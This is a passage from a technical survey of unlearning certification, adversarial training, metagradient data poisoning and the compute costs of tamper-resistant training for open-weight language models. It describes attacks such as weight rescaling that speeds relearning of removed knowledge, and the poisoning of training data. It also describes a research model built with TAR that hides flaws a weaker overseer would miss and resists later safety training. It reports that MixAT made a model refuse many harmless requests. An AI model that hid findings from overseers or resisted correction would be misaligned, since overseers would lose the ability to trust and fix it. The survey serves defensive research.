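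Their counterexample has one weight $a$. The input $x$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. A developer who has never used the harmful data releases the model with $a = 0$. Its output is always zero, so both kinds of information are zero. The attacker's loss is $(a-1)^2/2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one gradient step of size 1 sets $a = 1$ and makes every output correct. Information alone therefore cannot guarantee more than one step of resistance.

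In larger models, weights that produce the same behavior can train at very different speeds. A transformer's attention layers multiply "query" weights by "key" weights. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product unchanged, so the model's outputs and the information in its weights stay the same. But under plain gradient descent, the keys then move $\alpha^2$ times faster relative to their size and the queries $\alpha^2$ times slower, a factor of 64 at $\alpha = 8$. An attacker can do this rescaling in one pass over the weights, without any data.

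Rosati and colleagues tried this on the 6.9-billion-weight models of O'Brien and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps on biosecurity questions, with three seeds:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, $\alpha = 1/24$ | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
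| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights made it learn its training questions as quickly as the unfiltered model, and rescaling the unfiltered model's weights made it slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's resistance is an artifact of how its weights are scaled, but these results don't fully support that. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on held-out questions, though with three seeds the gap may be noise. The filtered model had also been rescaled to learn faster, while the unfiltered model it was compared with had not. The experiment does show that relearning speed is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

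A smaller experiment shows the same problem in a relearning test. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from BERT-Tiny, and the model then took an average of 252 steps to relearn it, while a control model that had never learned the skill took 75. A verifier who compared the two would conclude that none of the skill was left. But in one run, rescaling the unlearned model cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25, faster than the control. The researchers did not rescale the control, so it is unclear how much of that speed came from leftover knowledge.

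### What a certificate would need

To certify that a model matches one retrained without the forget set, a verifier would need a bound on the prediction error for that particular set across possible seeds, which MAGIC does not provide. MAGIC's results on random subsets are useful evidence, but the only direct check on a large, coherent forget set is to retrain without it at least a few times.

Certifying that relearning is expensive requires a lower bound on the cost of every attack the certificate covers. A simple bound shows what that involves. Suppose that all weights with the forgotten capability lie at least a distance $D$ from the released ones, that the attacker's gradient never exceeds $G$ along the way, and that the step size is at most $s$. Each step of plain gradient descent then covers at most $sG$, so the attacker needs at least

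$$\frac{D}{sG}$$

steps. In the one-weight counterexample all three numbers are 1, and the bound correctly gives one step.

Nobody knows how to find $D$ for a large network, because that would mean ruling out every closer set of weights with the capability. $G$ has to hold along every path the attacker might take, and the attacker chooses $s$. Rescaling the weights changes $D$ and $G$ without changing the model's behavior, so the certificate must also cover every rescaled version the attacker could easily make. It would have to state which optimizers, data and trainable weights it allows. Its bound could never exceed what it takes to teach the material to a model that had never seen it.

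Certifying unlearning requires a lower bound on how much training a model needs to relearn the knowledge. A gradient through training can't provide this bound, because it describes the effect of small changes around one particular run. It can help find successful attacks, but each one gives only an upper bound. For now, a developer could make the narrower claim that a specified search, with a specified budget and a known success rate on planted facts, failed to recover the knowledge.

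## Experiments on adversarial training against hostile training runs

A verifier can stop after finding a strong attack, but a developer doing adversarial training has to keep finding attacks and training the model to withstand them as the model changes. Developers have done this with large language models for attacks that change the model's input. It is much harder when the attack is itself a training run.

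### Attacks on inputs and activations

Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that do well under the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the desired output and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. Text is harder to attack this way than images, because words can't change by small amounts and a search over possible wordings takes a lot of compute. Newer methods therefore change the numbers the model computes from the text. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations in a later layer. Both attacks take only a few gradient steps.

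*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute these methods need on a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted to judge whether movie reviews are positive. In the main test, the attacker adds an optimized string of tokens to the review to change the model's verdict.

| Training method | Operations per training step (trillions) | Attack success |
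|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | 97% |
| R2D2 (searches over tokens) | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% |
| LAT | 167 | 2% |

LAT's attack has eight steps and takes about two-thirds of the compute, so it roughly triples the cost of a training step.

*MixAT* (2025) applies the idea to a larger chat model. It rephrases harmful requests to make them more persuasive, then perturbs the token vectors of the new versions. Training Qwen2.5-32B this way took 300 steps, or about five hours on two H200 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $53. Before training, at least one of the test attacks worked on each of 40 harmful requests, compared with only three of the 40 afterward. General knowledge barely changed, but the model became far too cautious, and its compliance with harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals fell from 99% to 47%.

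### When the attack is a training run

A 500-step fine-tuning attack takes about as much compute as 500 ordinary training steps, and the defender has to repeat it for every update of the defense. Even TAR's 64-step simulation takes far more compute than LAT's eight passes through a model with fixed weights.

A fine-tuning attack also needs much more memory than an input attack. Perturbing the token vectors of a 500-token prompt for Llama-3.1-8B means storing about 2 million extra numbers. Fine-tuning all the model's weights with Adam takes 24 billion, because it requires a separate copy of the 8 billion weights and two running averages for each weight. A batch of input attacks can also share one copy of the model, while each simulated fine-tuning run needs its own.

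Shortcuts that reduce the compute needed to simulate attacks have worked only up to a point, even for input attacks. When *MixAT* generated all its attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests vulnerable to at least one test attack rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. In another experiment, He and colleagues computed the attacks on a pruned copy of a 1.4-billion-weight model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers saved 20% of the training compute and raised attack success from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%. If attacks on weights behave similarly, a defender will need to simulate them on a recent and fairly complete copy of the model, which is what makes the simulation compute-intensive.

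Ordinary adversarial training also has some support from Danskin's theorem, whose conditions fine-tuning attacks usually break.

### Metagradients on the attacker's side

An adversary may instead control part of the data for the original training run. Until recently, neural networks seemed hard to damage this way, because an attacker who changed a small percentage of the training data struggled to reduce overall accuracy by more than that percentage.

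Engstrom and colleagues did much better with metagradients. They changed 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% that a single-layer network gets when trained on the clean images. The best earlier attack under the same limits only reduced accuracy to 91%.

The earlier attack first picks a set of bad weights and then looks for poison that would make training converge to them. A metagradient makes these target weights unnecessary because it measures how each pixel affects the trained model's loss. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model for every update of the poison, with a new random initialization and data order. This kept the poison from being specific to one run, but each update required at least one full training run.

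Their attacker knew the rest of the training data and the training algorithm, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. Still, the poison kept most of its effect when the victim used a more ordinary training recipe. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) also studies poisoning on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. It uses approximate metagradients to train a network that turns random noise into poisoned examples.

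There is less evidence for language models. Thrush and colleagues used metagradients to write training text that gave a model chosen properties. They note that these properties can be desirable or undesirable, but they did not test an attack meant to make a model unsafe.

### Three nested levels

A developer who wants to train against such an attacker has to solve

$$\min_d \; \max_p \; \Phi\big(x_T(d,p)\big),$$

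where $d$ is the defense, such as a set of data weights or a regularization strength, $p$ is the poison, $x_T(d,p)$ is the trained model and $\Phi$ is its error on clean data. To score one defense, the developer has to search for the best poison against it. To score one poison, the attacker has to train a model.

Suppose the defender makes 20 updates, the attacker makes 50 updates against each version of the defense, and a metagradient takes as much compute as four training runs.

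| Problem | Calculation | Equivalent training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the defense with no attacker | $20 \times 4$ | 80 |
| Optimize the poison against one fixed defense | $50 \times 4$ | 200 |
| Solve the full problem | $20 \times (50 \times 4 + 4)$ | 4,080 |
| Update the poison only once per defense update | $20 \times (4 + 4)$ | 160 |

For the small image classifier, with about 2,000 steps per run, solving the full problem takes about 8 million training steps, which is a lot but feasible. If the poison enters during pretraining, solving it would take thousands of pretraining runs, which no developer could afford.

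The total of 4,080 is also optimistic because it applies only if the attacker finds the best poison, which lets the defender hold the poison constant when differentiating. If the attacker stops early, the exact gradient has to pass through all 50 poison updates, each of which already contains a gradient through training. Averaging over random seeds would multiply the total further.

Updating the poison only once per defense update takes much less compute. But the defense is then never trained against a poison that has fully adapted to it, so it may only work against poisons that have partly adapted. To check for this, the developer could finish by running a full attack on the final defense, which would take another 200 runs.

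Tamper resistance has the same three levels if the attacker can choose the fine-tuning data and settings. TAR avoids the middle level, the attacker's choice, by drawing its simulated attacks from a fixed list. MLAC included a small part of that level by having the simulated attacker learn its own learning rate, but only on a tiny model.

### Experiments that include the attacker's search

Researchers have solved the full problem only at a very small scale. In *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization* (2021), a learner chooses a hyperparameter for a regression model, an attacker alters the training data to make the model less accurate, and the model trains on the altered data. The method takes 30 steps for the attacker and three for the model. As the researchers added noise to the test data in a diabetes dataset, the resulting model's error grew more slowly than that of a model tuned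 without an attacker. This is encouraging, but noise in the test data is a much weaker challenge than a new attack on the training data.

*Towards Differentiable Multilevel Optimization* (2024) repeats this kind of experiment with another way of computing the gradient, using 40 training examples and 100 validation examples. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), the learner also adapts its hyperparameters to an attacker who optimizes the attack and knows the training data, the model and any defense.

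*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a method that avoids nested training runs by alternating single steps by an attacker and a classifier. The classifier is a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on a limited number of training points. In each round, the attacker ranks the points by their influence on the boundary and flips the labels of a few chosen at random from the top of the list. The classifier then takes one gradient step on the altered data. Bal and colleagues prove that this process converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the steps are small.

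RoBERTa, a language model that predates modern chatbots, lost accuracy on movie reviews as the attacker flipped more labels, and FLORAL lost less. But FLORAL needs little compute because it uses a support vector machine, which already has a number showing how much each training point matters. Since a neural network has no such number, it has to be computed, and doing so with a metagradient takes as much compute as several training runs. The defense of Geiping and colleagues works on neural networks, but it too replaces the full search with a few steps.

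There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker optimizes training data against a language model while a defender optimizes the defense through the same training run.

### SEAL: choosing safe fine-tuning data

Researchers have solved a simpler problem on language models by leaving out the attacker's search. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data may receive some harmful examples and want to remove them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give each example $i$ a weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$ and solve

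$$\min_\omega \; L_{\text{safe}}\big(w^*(\omega)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\omega) = \arg\min_w \sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(w).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is its loss on a trusted set of safe answers. SEAL solves this with a penalty method like ScaleBiO's, then ranks the examples by weight and fine-tunes the model on the highest-ranked ones.

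The main fine-tuning set had 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. Shen and colleagues kept 80% of the set, so they removed about as many examples as were potentially unsafe. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a 50% win rate is a tie. On a test of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 69% of the comparisons when fine-tuned on the 80% that SEAL selected, and 56% when fine-tuned on a random 80%.

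Another experiment used the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3 to choose data for Merlinite-7B. Gains are in percentage points above a tie.

| Data kept | Time to train the selector | Fine-tuning time | Safety gain | Gain on intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | none | 13 hours | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL's top 80% | 20 hours | 13 hours | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Random 20% | none | 3 hours | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| SEAL's top 20% | 20 hours | 3 hours | 14.2 | 3.3 |

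SEAL was clearly useful when the company wanted to keep most of the data. When the company kept only 20%, a random 20% was just as safe, probably because less fine-tuning does less damage to the original safety training. Training the selector also took longer than the 16 hours needed to fine-tune on all the data, although a company could reuse the selected data to fine-tune other models.

None of this shows that SEAL would stop a deliberate poisoner, because the unsafe examples came from an existing dataset and nobody had optimized them to get past the selector. The version used in the experiments may also be especially easy to evade. To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped one of the two model copies that the penalty method normally compares, assuming the dropped copy's loss would be close to zero. The selector then lowers an example's weight mainly when the remaining copy predicts it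 poorly, so harmful examples that the model predicts well could keep a high rank.

### Making an unwanted behavior persist

TAR can protect harmful behaviors against later training as well as good ones. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used it to build a test case, a 35-billion-weight model that finds flaws in software but hides those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. Researchers can use such a model to test methods for getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

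After 64 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, the model trained without TAR reported 23% of the flaws it was supposed to hide, while the model trained with TAR reported 3%. The TAR model still hid most of the flaws after 384 steps, but it reported 40% of them by 512 steps, and its answers became incoherent with further training. It also kept hiding flaws after 64 steps of fine-tuning on answers in pirate-style English, which the simulated attacks had not included.

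TAR preserves whatever its outer loss rewards, so someone who controls an early training run could use it to protect an unwanted behavior from a later developer's safety training. The protection was much weaker against training on the task itself. The model reported 8% of the kinds of flaws it was hiding after two steps of fine-tuning on a weaker model's attempts to find them, and Finke and colleagues found that its resistance broke down soon afterward. A developer who suspects what a model is hiding therefore has a better chance of removing the behavior than one who relies on general fine-tuning.

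## Records and arithmetic: what developers do, and what these methods would cost them

Finke and colleagues used TAR on a model with 35 billion weights, but they built it for research. Whether such training suits a frontier release depends partly on what developers already do before they publish weights and on how much time and hardware it would take at that size.

### What developers have disclosed

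For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports and model cards of ten language-model families released between January and October 2025. They chose the most downloaded family from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Six of the ten developers mentioned curating data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and neither did the developers of the image and video generators in the same review. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model adversarially before release. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a technique without documenting it.

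*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's test of its model gpt-oss. The company tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, it collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking exercises in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields.

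This resembles the search for the strongest relearning test, except that people chose the data and the training environment without a metagradient. Backpropagating through such a run would be difficult because the inner loop includes web searches and commands, which have no derivative, but evolution strategies could handle it.

At least one other developer has since reported a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model for text, images and audio, on July 15, 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, also from the company, it does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard. It fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous capabilities.

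Both companies asked what their models could do once the safeguards were gone. If a model could do nothing very dangerous without them, its developer has no need for tamper resistance. That argument will no longer hold if open-weight models become dangerous enough, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer would then have to withhold the weights, filter the pretraining data or find a safeguard that lasts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists the rate at which safeguards degrade with an attacker's time, data and effort as an open research question, so a defender can't yet look up how long a simulated attack should be.

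As of early December 2026, no developer of a large open-weight model appears to have said that it used bilevel training to protect a release. Lack of expertise is probably not the whole reason, since Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have published code for computing exact metagradients.

### A frontier-sized example

*DeepSeek-V4* gives enough detail to estimate how much computation and memory these methods would need. Its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through six of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token. This reduces computation because each token uses only 49 billion weights. But an attacker can change all 1.6 trillion, so the memory needed for fine-tuning depends on the total.

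The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- The attacker trains every weight with Adam. At 12 bytes per weight, one optimizer state takes 19.2 terabytes.
- A fine-tuning step processes 4,096 tokens and takes one second.
- Differentiating a step takes as long as three ordinary steps.
- A chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second during pretraining.

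By the usual rule of six operations per token for each weight in use, pretraining on 33 trillion tokens took

$$6 \times (49\times10^{9}) \times (33\times10^{12}) \approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

operations, or about 6.7 million chip-hours.

One second per step is a guess, and every time below scales with it. By the same rule, a step takes $1.2\times10^{15}$ operations, about as many as a step in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, where each step took six seconds on two chips. Hundreds of chips could do this arithmetic in a small fraction of a second, so most of the second allows for moving data between them.

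### A first-order defense

With TAR's settings of 750 outer steps and 64 simulated attack steps, the attacks come to 48,000 steps, or 13 hours. Suppose the developer instead simulates the 3,375-step attack that Zloczower and colleagues used. One attack per outer step then takes

$$750 \times 3{,}375 = 2{,}531{,}250 \text{ steps} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

At 4,096 tokens per step, this is 10.4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining data.

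That percentage understates the resources the defense needs. The developer has to store two optimizer states, one for the model being defended and one for the attacker's copy. Together they take 38.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of 480 chips before counting gradients and activations. Running 480 chips for 29 days takes about 340,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the chip-hours for pretraining. This share is much larger than 0.03% because the chips spend most of each step waiting for data.

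Time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than total computation. Each attack step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and each new attack starts from weights the outer loop has just updated, so the steps can't run in parallel, even with more chips. For comparison, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion weights, says that all the post-training of the largest model took 13.3 days, including fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. The simulated attacks would take more than twice as long while processing about 3% as many tokens.

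Sampling several attacks per outer step adds no time if they run in parallel, but each additional attack needs another 240 chips. With 16 attacks running at once, the defense would use more than 40% of pretraining's chip-hours. Reusing attacks saves both time and chips. If one recorded displacement served ten outer steps, as PATCHER's design allows, the single-attack version would take three days instead of 29.

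The attacker has a large advantage because he runs his attack once, while the defender simulates it 750 times. On the same assumptions, a 3,375-step attack takes him 56 minutes. Doubling its length adds another 56 minutes for the attacker and another 29 days for a defender who wants to match him. At this size the attacker would also need 240 chips to train every weight, which is a real obstacle for an individual, although training only an adapter would take far fewer.

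### An exact gradient through a fine-tuning run

Now suppose the developer wants an exact gradient through a 1,000-step attack. Storing every state would take 19.2 petabytes (19,200 terabytes). REPLAY with $k = 10$ needs about

$$10\log_{10}1{,}000 = 30 \text{ states} \quad\text{and}\quad 1+\log_{10}1{,}000 = 4 \text{ training runs}.$$

Thirty states take 576 terabytes. They would take 360 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters, and about a petabyte for Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

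The four runs take 4,000 seconds and the backward steps another 3,000, so one metagradient takes just under two hours, and 750 outer steps take 61 days. The first-order method would take 9 days for attacks of the same length, so the exact method takes about seven times as long.

A data center can easily store 576 terabytes on disk, but writing to disk may be too slow. If each of 480 chips could write 5 gigabytes per second, saving one state would take 8 seconds, eight times as long as the training step that produced it. REPLAY saves all 1,000 states at the lowest level of its tree, ten at a time, so a developer would want to hold those ten states in 192 terabytes of the servers' main memory and put only the other twenty saved states on disk.

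REPLAY also requires a training step to give exactly the same result when repeated. In large training runs, steps often don't, because chips add numbers in varying order and rounding makes the result depend on that order. DeepSeek wrote software that fixes the order with little loss of speed, to make its own training easier to debug. This removes a practical obstacle to using REPLAY at this scale.

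The experts create a different problem because the output can jump when a token switches from one to another. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which experts a token uses, but a change past some threshold does, and backpropagation doesn't account for these switches. A 1,000-step run at 4,096 tokens per step involves over 200 million choices of expert, so even an exact gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of a change large enough to be useful. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports sudden spikes in the training loss, which token routing seemed to make worse. Most exact-gradient experiments on language models used models without experts, so they provide little evidence about how smooth training is with experts.

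### An exact gradient through pretraining

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took at least 350,000 pretraining steps. A developer would use a larger $k$ here, since storage is cheaper than repeating pretraining. With $k = 100$, REPLAY needs about

$$100\log_{100}350{,}000 \approx 277 \text{ states} \quad\text{and}\quad 1+\log_{100}350{,}000 \approx 3.8 \text{ runs}.$$

DeepSeek trained most of the weights with Muon, which keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. Each state therefore needs about 8 bytes per weight, or 12.8 terabytes, and 277 states need 3.5 petabytes. The backward steps add the equivalent of three more runs, for a total of 6.8 pretraining runs per metagradient. If pretraining takes two months, a single metagradient takes over a year.

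Five outer steps would take as much computation as 34 pretraining runs. Fifty steps, the number Engstrom and colleagues used to tune a small classifier's learning rates, would take the computation of 340 runs.

Choosing a model with fewer training steps barely reduces the number of runs REPLAY needs, because its formula depends on the logarithm of the number of steps. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens in batches of up to 134 million, which implies at least 127,000 steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 steps. REPLAY needs between 3.6 and 3.8 runs for each of the three models.

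Current pretraining recipes may also be too rough for the gradient to be useful. DeepSeek still trains some weights with Adam, and sets the small constant that prevents division by zero to $10^{-20}$. That is practically zero, the setting that gave non-finite scores in *MathaMAGICal*.

Muon, which *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes as the main optimizer in open frontier mixture-of-experts models with disclosed recipes since 2025, has a similar sensitivity. Before each update, it rescales the averaged gradient of a weight matrix so that all its independent directions have about the same strength. DeepSeek does this in ten rounds. In a direction where the average is close to zero, each of the first eight rounds multiplies it by 3.4445 and each of the last two by 2, for a total factor of

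$$3.4445^8 \times 2^2 \approx 79{,}000.$$

A tiny change in the data can therefore greatly change the update in that direction. The learning rate then shrinks the update, so the metagradient wouldn't necessarily explode, but a developer would have to measure metasmoothness before relying on the metagradient.

Computing a gradient through only the end of pretraining is much more practical. One metagradient through the last 1,000 steps, which cover 94 billion tokens, takes as much computation as 7,000 training steps, or 2% of pretraining. A metagradient through the last 100 steps takes 0.17%. Outside researchers could try this on the 375-billion-weight model from *K2-Horizon*, whose developers released 68 checkpoints and the pretraining data. To retrace the original steps exactly, the researchers would also need the optimizer's running averages.

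### Adapters, small proxies and lower precision

Simulating an attacker who trains only an adapter saves the most memory. If the adapter has 0.1% as many weights as the model, each of its optimizer states takes 19 gigabytes, and REPLAY's thirty states take 0.6 terabytes instead of 576. The frozen model still takes 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a defender who wants a gradient for all the released weights needs another 6.4 terabytes to accumulate it. The total fits on about 130 chips. Time falls much less than memory because the attack's steps still have to run in sequence. The defense also may not hold against an attacker who trains every weight.

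A small proxy model also reduces the time. If pretraining the proxy takes a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the large model, the computation for 34 proxy runs comes to 3.4% of one large run. This helps only if what is tuned on the proxy transfers to the large model, and even data weights may not. K2-Horizon's developers chose their data mix by predicting how each option would score at full scale, instead of relying on scores measured in small experiments, and this led them to use more web text.

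Lower precision saves the least storage. Keeping everything in 16-bit numbers would halve each state to 9.6 terabytes, but the developer would have to round the states during training itself, since rounding only the saved copies would make each replay differ slightly from the original run. Engstrom and colleagues' code needs 32-bit arithmetic, so even this halving may be unavailable for exact gradients.

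### The methods side by side

The first five rows use inner runs that train every weight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 1,000 steps. The outer loop takes 750 steps unless the row lists another number.

| Method | What it adjusts | Time | Chips needed for memory | Share of pretraining chip-hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Released weights | 9 days | 480 | 1.5% | Biased gradient |
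| Exact, with REPLAY | Released weights | 61 days | 480, plus 192 terabytes of server memory | 10% | Gradient may vanish or explode |
| Evolution strategies, 30 copies | Released weights | 9 days | 7,200 | 22% | Attack may leave too little signal |
| Evolution strategies, 20 outer steps | 20 attack settings | 39 days | 240 | 3% | Handles few metaparameters |
| Implicit, 100 Neumann terms | Data weights | 11 days | 240 | 1% | Assumes training has converged |
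| Exact, through pretraining, 5 outer steps | Data weights | Years | As for pretraining | 3,400% | Too much computation |

With 30 copies, evolution strategies give an extremely noisy gradient, and reducing the error to half the gradient's length would take about 13 trillion attacks per outer step. In the table, the search over 20 settings runs its 168 attacks per outer step one after another. With more chips, they could run in parallel, and the whole search would take about six hours. Implicit differentiation seems to need little compute, but it gives a gradient of zero for the released weights, so it can't replace the first three methods.

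The figures in each row are also for an outer loop that works on the first attempt. Sondej and colleagues searched hundreds of settings for MUDMAN on small models. If a developer needed just ten attempts at full scale, the first-order defense would take 15% of pretraining's chip-hours, and the exact one would take about as many chip-hours as pretraining.
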